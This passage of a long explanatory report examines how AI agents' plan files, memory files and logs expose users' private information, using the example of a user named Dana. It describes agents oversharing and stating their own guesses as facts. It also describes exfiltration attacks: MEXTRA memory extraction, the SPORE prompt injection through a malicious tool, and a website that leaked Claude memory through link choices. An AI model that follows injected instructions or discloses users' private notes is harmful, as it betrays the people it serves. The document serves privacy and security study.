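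A further test supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the names and codes that tied different notes to the same person, but left the service, place and date visible. In the 207 cases they could compare, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A plan file does the opposite by putting all the facts under one heading with the user's name.

Notes sometimes led to disclosures that the full conversations had not. This was true of a third of the disclosed cases across the six systems (56 of 168). Some of this may be chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Notes may also occasionally put two facts side by side that were too far apart in the conversations for the model to connect.

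MemJoin's conversations are also short and artificial. A real log might cover months, and models often overlook connections in text that long, so the advantage of notes could shrink or disappear. Qwen3.5-9B completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best. The researchers repeated the test with six other models, all of which disclosed some secrets, in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases depending on the model and memory system.

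### How a guess becomes a record

A note can also affect what the user says next. Suppose Dana's memory file contains the line "changing jobs in March". Weeks later she asks for a household budget, and the agent, assuming the move, allows for a gap between her last paycheck from the old job and her first from the new one. Dana replies that the gap will be longer because her new employer, Varley, pays at the end of the month, and the agent adds this to the file.

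Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured this effect with 300 simulated users. Each had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and health insurance, taken from one real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models each served as the assistant. After every conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to the user's record. The assistant could read these summaries during later conversations in only one of the study's two conditions. Every user held 80 conversations with each assistant in each condition.

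After every fifth conversation, the model read the whole record and tried to infer all 24 attributes. The researchers defined leakage as the share it inferred correctly, and they gave less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, so that these wouldn't dominate the result.

By the end, leakage was five to eight percentage points higher when the assistant could read its notes. The largest gap was for GPT-5.6 Terra, at 65% with notes and 57% without. The gap is more informative than the totals, because a model can get many attributes right by always choosing the most common answer. The gap generally widened with the number of conversations. In some early rounds, leakage was higher for assistants that could not read their notes, because their conversations were longer and the users typed more.

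The assistant's replies caused the difference. In the first message of a conversation, before the assistant had answered, users revealed an attribute at almost the same rate whether or not the assistant could read its notes. After that, 18.5% of messages revealed one when the assistant could read its notes, compared with 12.1% when it couldn't. More than a third of the replies written with notes carried over a value from an earlier conversation, and users mostly confirmed it or didn't correct it.

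To test whether this effect compounds, the researchers removed all mentions of certain attributes from the assistant's replies for ten conversations. Later disclosure of those attributes fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message would predict. Each mention had therefore made further mentions more likely, as with Dana's budget.

The same process preserves mistakes. Only 3% of the replies carried over a wrong value, but the simulated users corrected 31% of these. The assistants' models wrote 45% of the wrong values into the next summary uncorrected, although their instructions told them to record only what the user said. If Dana's agent wrongly assumes she is moving to another city, and she ignores the remark because her question was about something else, the next version of her file may list the move as a fact.

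Refusing to answer didn't reliably help either. In runs where the users avoided stating their attributes, a refusal to discuss health insurance shifted the model's later guesses towards "not covered". The share of correct guesses rose from 27% to 41% for people without insurance and fell from 90% to 71% for people who had it. The researchers didn't assign refusals at random, so other differences between the conversations could explain part of the change.

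Kaneko and colleagues removed most of the added leakage with a short instruction telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm the user's attributes unless the user raised them. Averaged over the two open-weight models they tested, leakage fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without access to notes. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed, going from 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5. Ratings of how well the replies fitted with earlier conversations fell from 4.5 to 4.2, still well above the 3.2 for assistants that couldn't read their notes.

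The instruction limits what the agent draws out of the user from then on, but it doesn't remove anything from files the agent has already written. It also wouldn't fully suit Dana's case, because her agent needs to bring up the move when she asks for help with it and keep it in mind when she asks the agent to email a colleague.

The researchers also ran a trial in which eight people brought requests from their own lives to an assistant over 30 conversations. They asked the participants not to state any of eight attributes, including their age, occupation and place of birth. By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of these attributes for each person. For every participant, it made more of its first correct guesses in conversations where the assistant could read its notes than in those where it couldn't. For seven of the eight, the model got at least one attribute right that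 they couldn't recall stating.

In the main experiment, when an agent used its notes, more information about the user ended up in both the conversation and the summary made from it. The effect also appeared with Mem0, which updates its notes in place as an agent updates a plan, and was about ten points for each of the two models tested with it. The main experiment doesn't show whether a summary reveals more than the conversation it came from, because both conditions stored summaries.

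### Dana's plan beside her conversation

Many of these effects are visible in a single plan. Suppose the agent wrote four lines of the plan from the following passages in Dana's conversation log.

| In the plan | In the conversation log |
|---|---|
| Keep 11 Feb clear: cardiology appointment, may need follow-up | A calendar entry with the word "Cardiology" and a time. Nobody mentioned a follow-up, but the agent allowed for one |
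| Give notice after the bonus arrives on 29 Jan | Dana asked when she should resign. The agent pointed out the bonus date and suggested waiting |
| Manager does not know yet | Dana asked the agent not to send anything to her work address, because she hadn't told anyone there |
| Dana worried about being sued | One remark, in a message about lawyers' fees, that she would hate to end up in court over this |

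The agent selected these passages from tens of thousands of words. It left out the contract's boilerplate and the law firms' opening hours, but also much that would have made Dana seem less decided. Perhaps she wrote at one point that she might stay if her employer offered her a promotion. Second thoughts are of little use in a plan, so the agent recorded a decision and a date.

The plan puts Dana's new employer, start date, finances, health and main fear on half a screen. The log contains everything in the plan that she or the calendar supplied, but a reader would have to find each item and recognise that it mattered. The plan's deadlines also make the information easier to act on. A manager who learned of the plan on 20 January would know that he had nine days before the bonus arrived.

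The plan also doesn't show who said what. The agent suggested waiting for the bonus, but in the file this looks like Dana's own intention. If her employer later accused her of taking the money in bad faith, the log could show that she had only asked about timing. Similarly, the agent's precaution about the follow-up appointment reads like a medical fact. Recording each note's source, as OpenClaw advises, would help.

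The ticks beside completed items also carry information. An employer could use the ticked item "Read employment contract. Non-compete: clause 14, 12 months" to help prove that Dana knew about the restriction, even though the agent opened the document and she never claimed to have read the clause.

If the agent misread the contract and the restriction actually lasts six months, anyone can check the clause in the log, but the plan contains only the wrong number. In a later session, the agent might tell a lawyer that Dana is bound for a year, and neither would have a reason to doubt it.

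The plan and the conversation log both mention other people, but the plan mentions them mainly because of their connection to Dana's secret. Anyone who reads the file learns that Varley is hiring from a rival and that the manager doesn't know about it. Neither Varley nor the manager took part in the conversation.

### The case that logs are worse

A strong counterargument is that almost everything in a plan comes from the log, which contains far more. Anyone with the log, some time and a language model can write the notes themselves, and probably better ones. The MemJoin result supports this, since the model disclosed more secrets when given the original conversations than when given any system's notes.

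Dash and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They taught three open-weight models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then ran them on more than 13,000 of the participants' messages, including many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. About a third of the resulting notes contained sensitive information, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had already excluded most messages with no personal content. The number of notes makes a larger difference, since ChatGPT had saved nothing from thousands of messages from which a model could extract something personal. The imitating models needed less than half a second per message.

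Logs also contain raw material that an agent would have no good reason to put in a plan. If an agent prints a settings file to find out why a program fails, any password in the file goes into the log. Notes usually contain less of this material, and Codex, for example, redacts secrets from the memories it generates. Secrets can still leak into notes, but finding only two credentials among Garimella's 12,112 memories suggests that this is uncommon.

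An incident with Meta's Muse showed that people put sensitive work information into their conversations. Users could share a Muse chat by sending someone a link. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that researchers gained access to 6,800 shared conversations in October 2026, some with internal company documents, and that Meta suspended the feature. The exposed material was similar to Dana's conversation. It included data on employees' absences and a job candidate's preparation for a confidential search, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026).

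TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) describes how the researchers found the chats through their web addresses. Each shared chat had its own hostname, made up of a descriptive title and a random identifier, and both parts could appear in searchable records of the domain name system, the internet's directory of hostnames. The random identifier would have made an address hard to guess, but it offered no protection once the address was in a public record.

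The incident only partly supports the case against logs. Users had chosen to share these chats with somebody, so the incident isn't evidence of how often stored logs leak compared with memory files. The descriptive title is also a small note about the conversation. A title such as "leaving for Varley, non-compete" would have revealed Dana's plan to leave before anyone opened the link.

A conversation log contains all the information about the user in a plan that an agent writes during that conversation, except the agent's own guesses. A memory file can draw on months of conversations, so the log of only one of them may not contain everything in the file. Logs also omit much of the material in notes from a user's screen activity or email, such as those that Computer History and Muse produce, because it never appeared in a conversation.

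### Which record reveals more to whom

If Dana's manager is the reader, the plan is a greater danger to Dana than the log. If he opens the folder while looking for something else, he can read the whole plan in half a minute. He would probably give up on the log after a few pages of contract text. He could search the log, but he would need to know to search for "Varley", which is in the first line of the plan.

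An investigator or opposing lawyer with the full log has weeks to read it and software to help. They can learn more from it than from the plan, and it contains Dana's own words, which are harder to explain away than an agent's summary. The log is also the fairer record, because it preserves her doubts and shows which ideas came from the agent. If they obtained only the plan, Dana might well want the log disclosed too.

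A thief looking for passwords would also prefer the log, particularly if the agent has been running commands on the user's computer. But someone planning impersonation or blackmail might start with the memory file, which lists the relevant facts about the user and the people close to her. TIME's description of Muse's pages suggests how useful such a list could be to a thief.

The agent is the most frequent reader of these files. When it drafts an email or fills in a form for Dana, what it reveals depends mainly on the notes it has loaded, not on old logs. It could repeat the line about Dana's manager in a message to a colleague because it may have just read that line, but it is unlikely to repeat the password in last month's log.

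## Who can read the files where they are stored

Dana's manager, a thief and a lawyer may each want a different file, but each can read only the files they can access. If Dana uses Claude Code on the laptop her employer manages, her plan file, memory file and conversation log are all in `.claude`, a hidden folder in her user account's home folder. Anthropic's *Jelajahi direktori .claude* lists one subfolder for plans, one for task lists and one for both memories and transcripts. If she used the career-planning app instead, the files would be on its developer's servers, where different people could access them.

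### Later sessions and subagents

The files are meant for the agent's later sessions. In Claude Code, the index line about Varley isn't loaded into sessions that Dana starts in other projects, but an agent working in another project could still open the file if it had permission to read her home folder.

A subagent can use notes from one project in another if its memory is in the folder that serves all of the user's projects. For example, a subagent that checked Dana's non-compete clause in one project could bring its notes on the clause into another. If Dana turns off Claude Code's memory feature, her subagents also stop using their memories, according to Anthropic.

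### Other programs in Dana's account

Operating systems control access to files mainly by user account. Each file has an owner, with one set of permissions for the owner and others for everyone else. A program runs with the rights of the user who starts it, so it can normally open any file that the user can. Most phone apps are confined to their own storage, but desktop programs have traditionally shared the user's files.

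Anthropic says Claude Code writes data to its folder in plaintext, so any text editor can display it. For conversation logs and the history of typed prompts, the company calls file permissions "the only protection". Permissions can stop another account on Dana's laptop from reading the files, but they don't stop a PDF converter, a game or a second AI agent that she runs herself.

Other agents have the same weakness. Before people turned on Chronicle, the predecessor of Computer History, OpenAI warned them that Chronicle stored memories unencrypted on the device, where other programs in the same account could normally read them. According to Moonshot AI's *Data locations*, its agent also keeps plan files in the same session folder as its complete communication record, so a program that finds a plan has probably found the full record too.

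*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues the files that four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, leave on a computer. Any program running with the user's permissions can often read these files. Kramer argues that they deserve protection even when they contain no passwords, because they show what the user is working on and intends to do. Security teams already watch browser profiles and command histories for similar reasons, but they monitor agent files less closely.

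The security company SpecterOps published this work with a toolkit that helps security testers find such files, including the plans that one agent writes. Kramer rates conversation logs as the most useful files to an intruder after login credentials, because they contain most of the user's work and intentions. Kramer's demonstration used a few personal computers, so it shows what the files can reveal but not how often intruders look for them.

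Add-on tools can also read these files. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool the user installs for an agent inherits the agent's access to files, including its memory.

### Other people who use the laptop

File permissions should stop a relative or colleague with a separate account on the laptop from reading an agent's files, if the agent's maker has set them properly. On Macs and Linux computers, `-rw-r--r--` means the owner can read and change a file and everyone else can read it. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs with these permissions. The logs could include passwords users had typed into the chat.

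On a shared workstation with open home folders, anyone with an account could have read those logs. A closed home folder would still have blocked other accounts, and the makers may have changed the setting since.

On Macs and Linux computers, Claude Code's scratchpad is outside the user's home folder, in the system's temporary area, normally `/tmp`, which all accounts share. If the permissions on Claude Code's own subfolder were too loose, other accounts could read the files in it, even if the home folder were closed to them.

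Someone who sits down at Dana's unlocked laptop is already using her account, so file permissions don't stop them. Disk encryption doesn't stop them either, because it mainly protects a laptop that is switched off.

### The employer

An employer that manages Dana's laptop normally has administrator rights, which let it open files regardless of the permissions Dana has set. It can usually do this remotely through management software.

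Claude Code lets employers set rules on the machines their staff use. According to Anthropic, a company can install an instruction file that applies to everyone on a machine, and users can't exclude it with the setting that excludes other instruction files. The company can also set how long Claude Code keeps old transcripts and check that its machines follow that rule. These features don't copy Dana's notes to her employer, but they do limit her control over the software.

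Dana's employer may come across her agent's files without looking for information about her. Kramer's toolkit includes ready-made searches that show a security team which agent files exist on the company's computers and who can access them. This is a reasonable precaution, since the files can contain company passwords. The team might be able to make this inventory without opening any files, but if it includes file names, `job-change.md` in Dana's memory folder could attract attention.

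Very little in the software prevents Dana's employer from reading her plan. Company policy and the law may forbid it, depending on where she works.

### Colleagues and strangers who receive the project

Programmers usually share a project through a repository, a folder with a history recorded by a program such as Git. Committing a file adds it to that history, and colleagues who download the repository receive the file. Claude Code stores its main memory outside the project, so the memory stays out of the repository unless somebody copies it in.

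A subagent's notes may be stored in a project folder meant for sharing with the team. Anthropic recommends this location as the default, which makes sense for a code reviewer that has noticed a recurring bug. If the notes were about Dana's contract, Git would still have the earlier version after she deleted them, and anyone could read it if the repository were public.

#### Credentials in public repositories

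Several companies have searched public code for secrets in agent-related files. The most relevant study, Radware's *The New .env*, covered about 100,000 instruction files from roughly 45,000 public GitHub repositories. A deliberately broad pattern search flagged 24,441 files. Claude Haiku then separated real credentials from placeholders, and the researchers checked by hand every credential it accepted as real.

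They found about 100 credentials for outside services that looked like they worked, and around 300 weaker ones, such as test passwords. Of the keys they could safely try, 60% still worked. In the file type with the highest overall rate, 0.7% of files contained a credential of either kind.

Radware concluded that people had typed most of these credentials themselves, because only 10% to 16% of the changes that introduced one carried any sign of an AI author. The true share from agents could be higher, since they don't always label their changes. Radware also found keys that an agent had saved under the heading "Gemini Added Memories", which is a small piece of direct evidence that an agent's notes can end up in a public repository.

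In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. The developers had apparently put it in the instruction file for the agent to use. Radware sells security software for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it explains its method in detail and reports modest rates.

Two other searches covered material further from an agent's notes:

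- GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 were valid.
- ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) estimated that 2.4% of public repositories with folders from AI coding tools had sensitive data somewhere in their history. The only sample size it mentions is 100 repositories, which is too small to support such a precise figure.

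#### Published packages and copied folders

Developers can also publish these files in a software package. If a user tells Claude Code to always allow a command, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project's `.claude` folder. npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, builds packages from the project folder and doesn't exclude `.claude` by default.

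Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* found this settings file in 428 of about 46,500 npm packages. Thirty-three of those files contained credentials, including a username and password for npm. A package's author can discourage people from installing a published version, but copies remain available.

A subagent's project memory is in the same `.claude` folder as the settings file, so it could be published in the same way.

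All of these searches were for credentials, so their results tell us little about how often personal notes become public. Credentials are also easier for software to find, because many have a recognisable format. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that existing detectors were built for secrets in program code and can miss those in plain-language instructions. A detector is unlikely to flag a line such as "manager does not know yet", because it contains no credential.

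People can also share the files by hand. Dana might copy her whole Codex folder for a colleague who wants the same setup, forgetting that it contains her memory files. OpenAI advises users to review these files before sharing the folder, even though Codex removes secrets from the notes it generates. "Secrets" most likely means passwords and keys, so Codex probably would not remove the name of Dana's next employer.

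### Backup and sync services

Backup programs often copy the whole home folder, including hidden folders. Trail of Bits lists cloud backups as one way configuration files with credentials can reach other people, and those backups would also include any agent files in the same home folder.

Anyone with the password to the backup account can read the copy. The storage company may be able to read it too, unless Dana encrypted the backup with a key that only she has. On a managed laptop, the employer may run the backup. The backup is less likely to include Dana's scratchpad, because backup programs commonly skip temporary files.

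### The deployer

The career-planning app's developer stores the files, so the permissions on Dana's laptop don't affect who can read them. The developer's engineers and support staff may be able to, depending on the company's internal rules. The developer's hosting company may also have access.

Claude uses the same `/memories` path for every user, so the developer's code must connect that path to separate storage for each person. If a faulty app used one folder for everyone, another user's agent would list `dana_job_move.md` at the start of its next session.

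### The provider

Claude Code runs on Dana's laptop, but the model behind it normally runs on servers operated by Anthropic or a cloud company, so the notes stored on her laptop also pass through those servers. When the agent writes a note, the model generates the text on the servers, which send it to the laptop. When the agent needs the note again, Claude Code sends the text back. It also sends the index of Dana's memory folder in every session she starts in that project.

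The provider may also use what it receives. OpenAI's documentation for Chronicle said that a later session might include relevant memories, and that OpenAI could use their contents to improve its models if the user's ChatGPT settings allowed it. A written summary of Dana's screen could therefore become training data. OpenAI did not train on the screenshots used to make those memories, and it did not keep them on its servers after processing unless the law required it.

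*Is my data used for model training* states that Anthropic may use the whole related conversation and "any content" to improve its models. This excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it has been copied directly into the conversation.

The company's description is somewhat unclear about data that an agent rewrites. If Dana's agent read her calendar through such a connection, the exclusion would cover the raw entry. But the line "cardiology appointment, may need follow-up" is the agent's own text, and would probably count as part of the conversation once the agent wrote or loaded it.

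Text still leaves the laptop when Claude Code users refuse to let Anthropic train on it. Anthropic says it normally keeps their data for 30 days, compared with five years for consumers who agree to training. It may also analyse conversations that it flags for a safety review.

Dana can also use Claude Code in a web browser. Anthropic runs these sessions on its own virtual machines and stores the session data there, so even the working copy is not on Dana's computer.

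### Malware

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords and valuable files from a computer and send them to a criminal. They usually run in the victim's own account, so file permissions do little to protect agent files from them.

Hudson Rock, a company that investigates data-stealing malware, reported that an infostealer took files from a victim's OpenClaw installation. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) dates the incident to February 2026. The stolen files included access keys, the agent's persona file `soul.md` and its long-term memory, `MEMORY.md`.

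The malware collected OpenClaw's files through a broad search for sensitive file types and folder names. It had no feature specifically for OpenClaw, but Hudson Rock expected criminals to add such features soon, as they had for web browsers and the messaging app Telegram.

The theft of the memory file is well documented, but the file's contents are less certain. Hudson Rock published an image of `soul.md` and wrote that the memory files "likely" contained records of the victim's activities, private messages and calendar events. That is plausible given what OpenClaw agents write, but the report doesn't quote any of those notes. The report covers only one victim, so it can't show how common such thefts are.

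Malware can also arrive through the packages that programmers install. OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026) describes three packages that collected the contents of developers' home folders. They ran when a developer installed them and again whenever someone opened an affected project in Claude Code. The packages were designed to steal credentials, but they could also have collected the memory files that Claude Code and Codex keep in the home folder.

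### The readers of Dana's three files

The table assumes that Dana uses Claude Code on her employer's laptop with its usual settings. The row for the deployer assumes that she uses the career-planning app instead.

| Reader | Plan file | Memory file | Conversation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later sessions | If the agent opens it | The index in every session in that project, and other notes when the agent opens them | When Dana resumes the session |
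| Subagents | If they open it or the main agent passes it on | Usually only a fork, which inherits what the main agent has loaded | Usually only a fork, which inherits the current conversation |
| Other programs in her account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other accounts on the laptop | Only if permissions are too loose | Only if permissions are too loose | Only if permissions are too loose |
| Her employer | Yes, with administrator rights | Yes, with administrator rights | Yes, with administrator rights |
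| Colleagues who share the repository | Only if somebody copies it into the project | Not the main memory, but possibly a subagent's project memory | Only if somebody copies it into the project |
| Backup or sync service | If it copies her home folder without a key that only she has | Same as the plan file | Same as the plan file |
| The deployer | Yes, in the app's storage | Yes, in the app's storage | Yes, if the app keeps logs |
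| The provider | When the agent writes or loads it | The index in every session in that project, and other notes when the agent writes or loads them | During the session, and again if she resumes it |
| Malware in her account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

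## How an agent passes its notes to outsiders

An outsider can learn about Dana's plans without access to her laptop. Her agent reads the plan file and then writes emails, fills in forms and sends requests to websites, and any of these can contain something from the file. File permissions don't prevent this, because the agent has to be able to read its own notes.

Sometimes an outsider deliberately deceives an agent into revealing its notes. In other cases, the agent mentions a remembered fact to the wrong person without being attacked. Researchers have measured attacks more closely than these unprompted disclosures. Many of their tests used searchable databases of stored records, so applying the results to a plan file requires some inference.

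### From the plan file to an email

Suppose Dana asks the agent to tell her colleague Tom that she can't make a meeting on 11 February. The agent opens her plan, finds the date and writes: "Dana has a cardiology appointment that day and would like to move the meeting." Nobody deceived the agent, but Tom now knows something about Dana's health.

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage (CIPL), which divides the path from stored information to a leak into stages. Five of the stages describe what happened to Dana's plan.

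| Stage | What happens | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive source | The system stores private information | The plan file is in the agent's storage |
| Selection | The system picks out some of it for the current request | The agent opens the file and receives all eight lines |
| Assembly | The system combines the selected text with the request | The plan and Dana's request are in the context window together |
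| Execution | The model produces a result | The model drafts the email |
| Observation | Somebody outside sees some of the result | Tom reads the email |

A sixth stage, extraction, covers how an attacker recovers the private items from what they can see. Tom only has to read.

An agent that opens a short plan file usually gets all of it, whereas a database usually returns the few records that best match a request. When the agent opens the plan to answer a question about one date, the non-compete clause, the bonus and the line about Dana's manager also enter its context window.

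The outsider may also see text other than the agent's final answer. Huang and colleagues include the details an agent sends to a tool, the results the tool returns and the record of the agent's steps. If Dana's agent had moved the meeting in a shared calendar and typed "cardiology" into the description, everyone invited could have read it, even if the agent's reply to Dana was only "Done".

The framework separates internal exposure from external leakage. Internal exposure concerns *U*, the set of private items that the system selects for a request, and external leakage concerns *V*, the set that an outsider can recover from the visible result. If each line of Dana's plan counts as one item, the email to Tom has eight items in *U* and one in *V*.

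Huang and colleagues use two rates to compare attacks:

- The any-extraction rate is the share of attempts in which *V* contains at least one item.
- The complete extraction rate is the share in which *V* contains every item in *U*, or *U* ⊆ *V*.

The email to Tom would count only towards the any-extraction rate. Both rates weight all items equally, which suits comparisons between systems but doesn't reflect how much each disclosure matters to Dana. She could accept Tom knowing what she is willing to pay a lawyer, but she could lose the bonus over the single line "manager does not know yet".

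### Attacks on a memory that users share

Huang and colleagues credit MEXTRA, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, as the first systematic demonstration that an outsider could extract private requests from an agent's memory. Some agents store past requests and retrieve those most similar to a new one as examples. The MEXTRA attacker typed requests into the agent like any other user, without access to its model or database. Carefully worded requests led the agent to repeat the stored requests it had just retrieved.

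This attack threatens other people only if users share a memory, because the attacker's request has to retrieve somebody else's record. If Dana's career-planning app mistakenly used one folder for all its users, a stranger could try to retrieve her plan.

For the CIPL experiments, Huang and colleagues adapted two MEXTRA settings, an agent that answers questions about electronic health records and an agent that acts on websites. Each agent had 200 stored records and retrieved three or four for every request. The researchers did five runs with each of five models, including GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, and sent 30 attack requests per run. They also attacked a system that answers from a small document collection and another that passes private information through software tools. In all four systems, the attacker's own requests could reach the private material.

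| Target of the attack | Attempts that revealed something | Attempts that revealed everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the health-records agent | 100% | 100% |
| Memory of the web agent | 100% | 100% |
| Document collection | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Details sent to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the attacker | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The ranges cover the five models. The 100% for memory means that the agents revealed every record they retrieved, but they did not retrieve most of the records they had stored. Thirty requests revealed 55 of the 200 records in the health agent's memory and 57 of the 200 in the web agent's. More requests would presumably have revealed more records.

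All five models also gave exactly the same result in every memory run. This suggests that the test was too easy to reveal differences between them, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a finished product with its own protections.

The attacks on the document collection usually revealed something but seldom everything. Having the system retrieve more text didn't make complete leaks more common. When the number of retrieved documents doubled from two to four, MiniMax-M2.5 revealed something in every attempt, but its complete extraction rate fell from 21% to 6%. The collection contained only five documents, so this was a small test.

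The researchers also sent the tool system requests that kept the task but left out the wording meant to extract information. The system then revealed something in at most 7% of attempts with any model, and in none with several of them. The high rates in the table therefore came from the attack, not ordinary work. This comparison covered only the tool system, so it doesn't show how often an agent reveals its memory when nobody is trying to extract it.

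Software that looks for exact matches can miss leaks. The researchers read 200 of the outputs themselves and found sensitive information in 100. The automatic check had missed 12 of those because the model had reworded or shortened the private text. A filter that searched Dana's outgoing email for "cardiology" would miss "she's seeing a heart specialist that day".

### A malicious tool and a separate memory

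Many companies now prevent attacks like MEXTRA by giving each user a separate memory. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory system Mem0 all do this. A stranger who asks the agent about Dana gets nothing, because the agent searches only the stranger's notes.

Gao and colleagues tested an attack that works even when agents keep each user's memory separate, as the agents in their experiments did. Those agents carried a user's notes from one session to the next. The attacker was the developer of an outside tool that the agent used, such as a weather service. Because the agent loads the user's notes into its context window and then sends requests to the tool, private information can reach the developer without anyone breaking into another user's memory.

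The attack relies on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. A tool's reply goes into the same context window as the user's request, and models can't always tell which of the two to obey. Many agents also search their memory for notes related to what they have just read, so a malicious reply can influence both which notes an agent retrieves and what it does with them.

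A developer who attacks an agent through a tool has fewer chances to extract data than an attacker who can question the agent directly. A weather tool, for example, receives a request only when the user asks about the weather, and agent software commonly stops after 5 to 20 tool calls per user request. The SPORE attack gets around these limits by leaving instructions in the agent's memory that can restart the extraction in later conversations, even if the user doesn't use the tool again.

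In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, SPORE extracted 80% of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered the tool, and 47% when users triggered it only 20 times. If users signed in to the tool with an account, the attacker could also link the extracted records to individual people.

The researchers chose agents that retrieve memories automatically from a searchable database. In Dana's agent, the model itself has to open the plan file, so these percentages don't apply to her case. The file might be harder to reach, since the attacker would have to get the agent to open it. But much of SPORE's design is for finding hundreds of scattered records, while a single reading of Dana's plan would expose everything in it. In Claude Code, the index line about Varley would reveal the main secret to the attacker even without the file.

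SPORE also shows that an agent's notes can help the attacker. An agent that writes down whatever seems useful might save a malicious instruction along with facts about its user. OpenClaw's rule against moving untrusted material into long-term memory addresses this risk, at least for its scheduled background process.

### The website that learned from Claude's memory

In July 2026, Paul, a computer science student, showed that a website could obtain personal information from the memory of a widely used assistant, the everyday Claude app. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes the test, which he ran on his own account. He didn't test Claude Code.

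The app's memory had two parts. In every conversation, Claude received a summary of a few paragraphs about the user, which the system updated daily from recent chats. Claude could also search the user's full conversation history. This memory belonged to one account, and Paul considered the storage itself secure, but combining the memory with web browsing created a danger.

The programmer Willison (2026) describes a "lethal trifecta" that puts an assistant at risk: private data, exposure to text that a hostile person may have written, and a way to send information out. Claude's web tool supplied the last two, because it could read a hostile page and the website's owner could see every address it requested.

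Anthropic had anticipated the obvious attack, in which a page tells Claude to put the user's details into a new web address and visit it. Claude could open an address only if it came from the user, a web search or a link on a page Claude had already opened. Paul found a gap in the rule about links. A website's owner decides which links to offer and can see which ones a visitor follows, so Claude could pass information to the owner through its choice of links.

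His test site gave Claude a false reason to identify its user. By the time Claude finished its reply, the site had received Paul's full name, employer and home town, and nothing in the conversation indicated this. The site showed the deceptive text only to Claude, so a person checking the page would have had no reason to suspect it.

According to Willison, Anthropic replied that it had already identified the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward for reporting it. The company has since fixed the problem by stopping the web tool from following links on pages it has opened. Paul's demonstration involved one account and three facts. It shows that such a leak was possible in a finished product with safeguards, but it can't show how often anyone used the method against other people.

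Dana's search for a lawyer meets the same three conditions. The agent has her plan in its context window, reads pages from a dozen unfamiliar law firms and can send requests to any of them. One compromised website might be enough for an attempt to extract the plan, and whether it succeeded would depend on the model and on the limits its harness places on browsing.

### Messages between agents

A leak can also begin inside the system, before any outsider is involved. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare agent that scheduled appointments. The confirmation it produced contained nothing improper, but its message to a second agent included the patient's complete medical record, which anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed.

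Dana's agent could also share more than necessary when it hands work to a subagent. To find a lawyer with a free evening, the subagent needs her price limit and perhaps the subject of the contract, but the main agent might paste in the whole plan because that is quicker than choosing the relevant lines.

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured leaks of private details in 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private details, such as diagnoses or account numbers, but the agents needed only three of them. Experts in each field helped decide which details were necessary. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unnecessary detail appeared in the final output, in a message between agents or in the agents' shared memory.

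Five models carried out each task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. Excluding a few failed runs left 4,979 pairs to compare. Half of the tasks involved no attacker. In a quarter, a weak attacker controlled something the agents read, such as a web page. In the rest, a strong attacker controlled part of the system, such as a tool.

| Where an unnecessary detail appeared | All runs with two agents | No attacker | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
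|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% | 26.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 66.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 45.9% |

In 41.7% of the runs with two agents, private details leaked into a message or the shared memory but not into the final output, so checking only the final output would have missed them. Single agents leaked private details in 43.2% of their final outputs, so dividing the work made the final outputs cleaner but spread private details inside the system.

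The shared memory in this experiment belonged to agents working on the same task, and other users had no access to it, so most of these "leaks" would count as internal exposure in CIPL's terms. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish between oversharing, where an agent shares more than its task requires, the added risk this creates, and an actual breach, where an unauthorised person gets the data. Their main figures measure oversharing, which still matters because a message or memory entry can end up in a log, reach a compromised tool or stay in storage after the task is finished.

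The attacker made almost no difference to any of the rates, so the agents seem to have done most of the oversharing in normal operation. The researchers also report that about 80% of attacks succeeded, but they counted an attack as successful if any private detail leaked during the run. Since the agents leaked about as often without an attacker, this number doesn't show that the attacks caused the leaks.

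In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attackers, messages contained unnecessary details in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks, but the table contradicts this. The choice of tasks or the setup may explain the difference, so it would be unwise to treat 69% as a general rate for agents.

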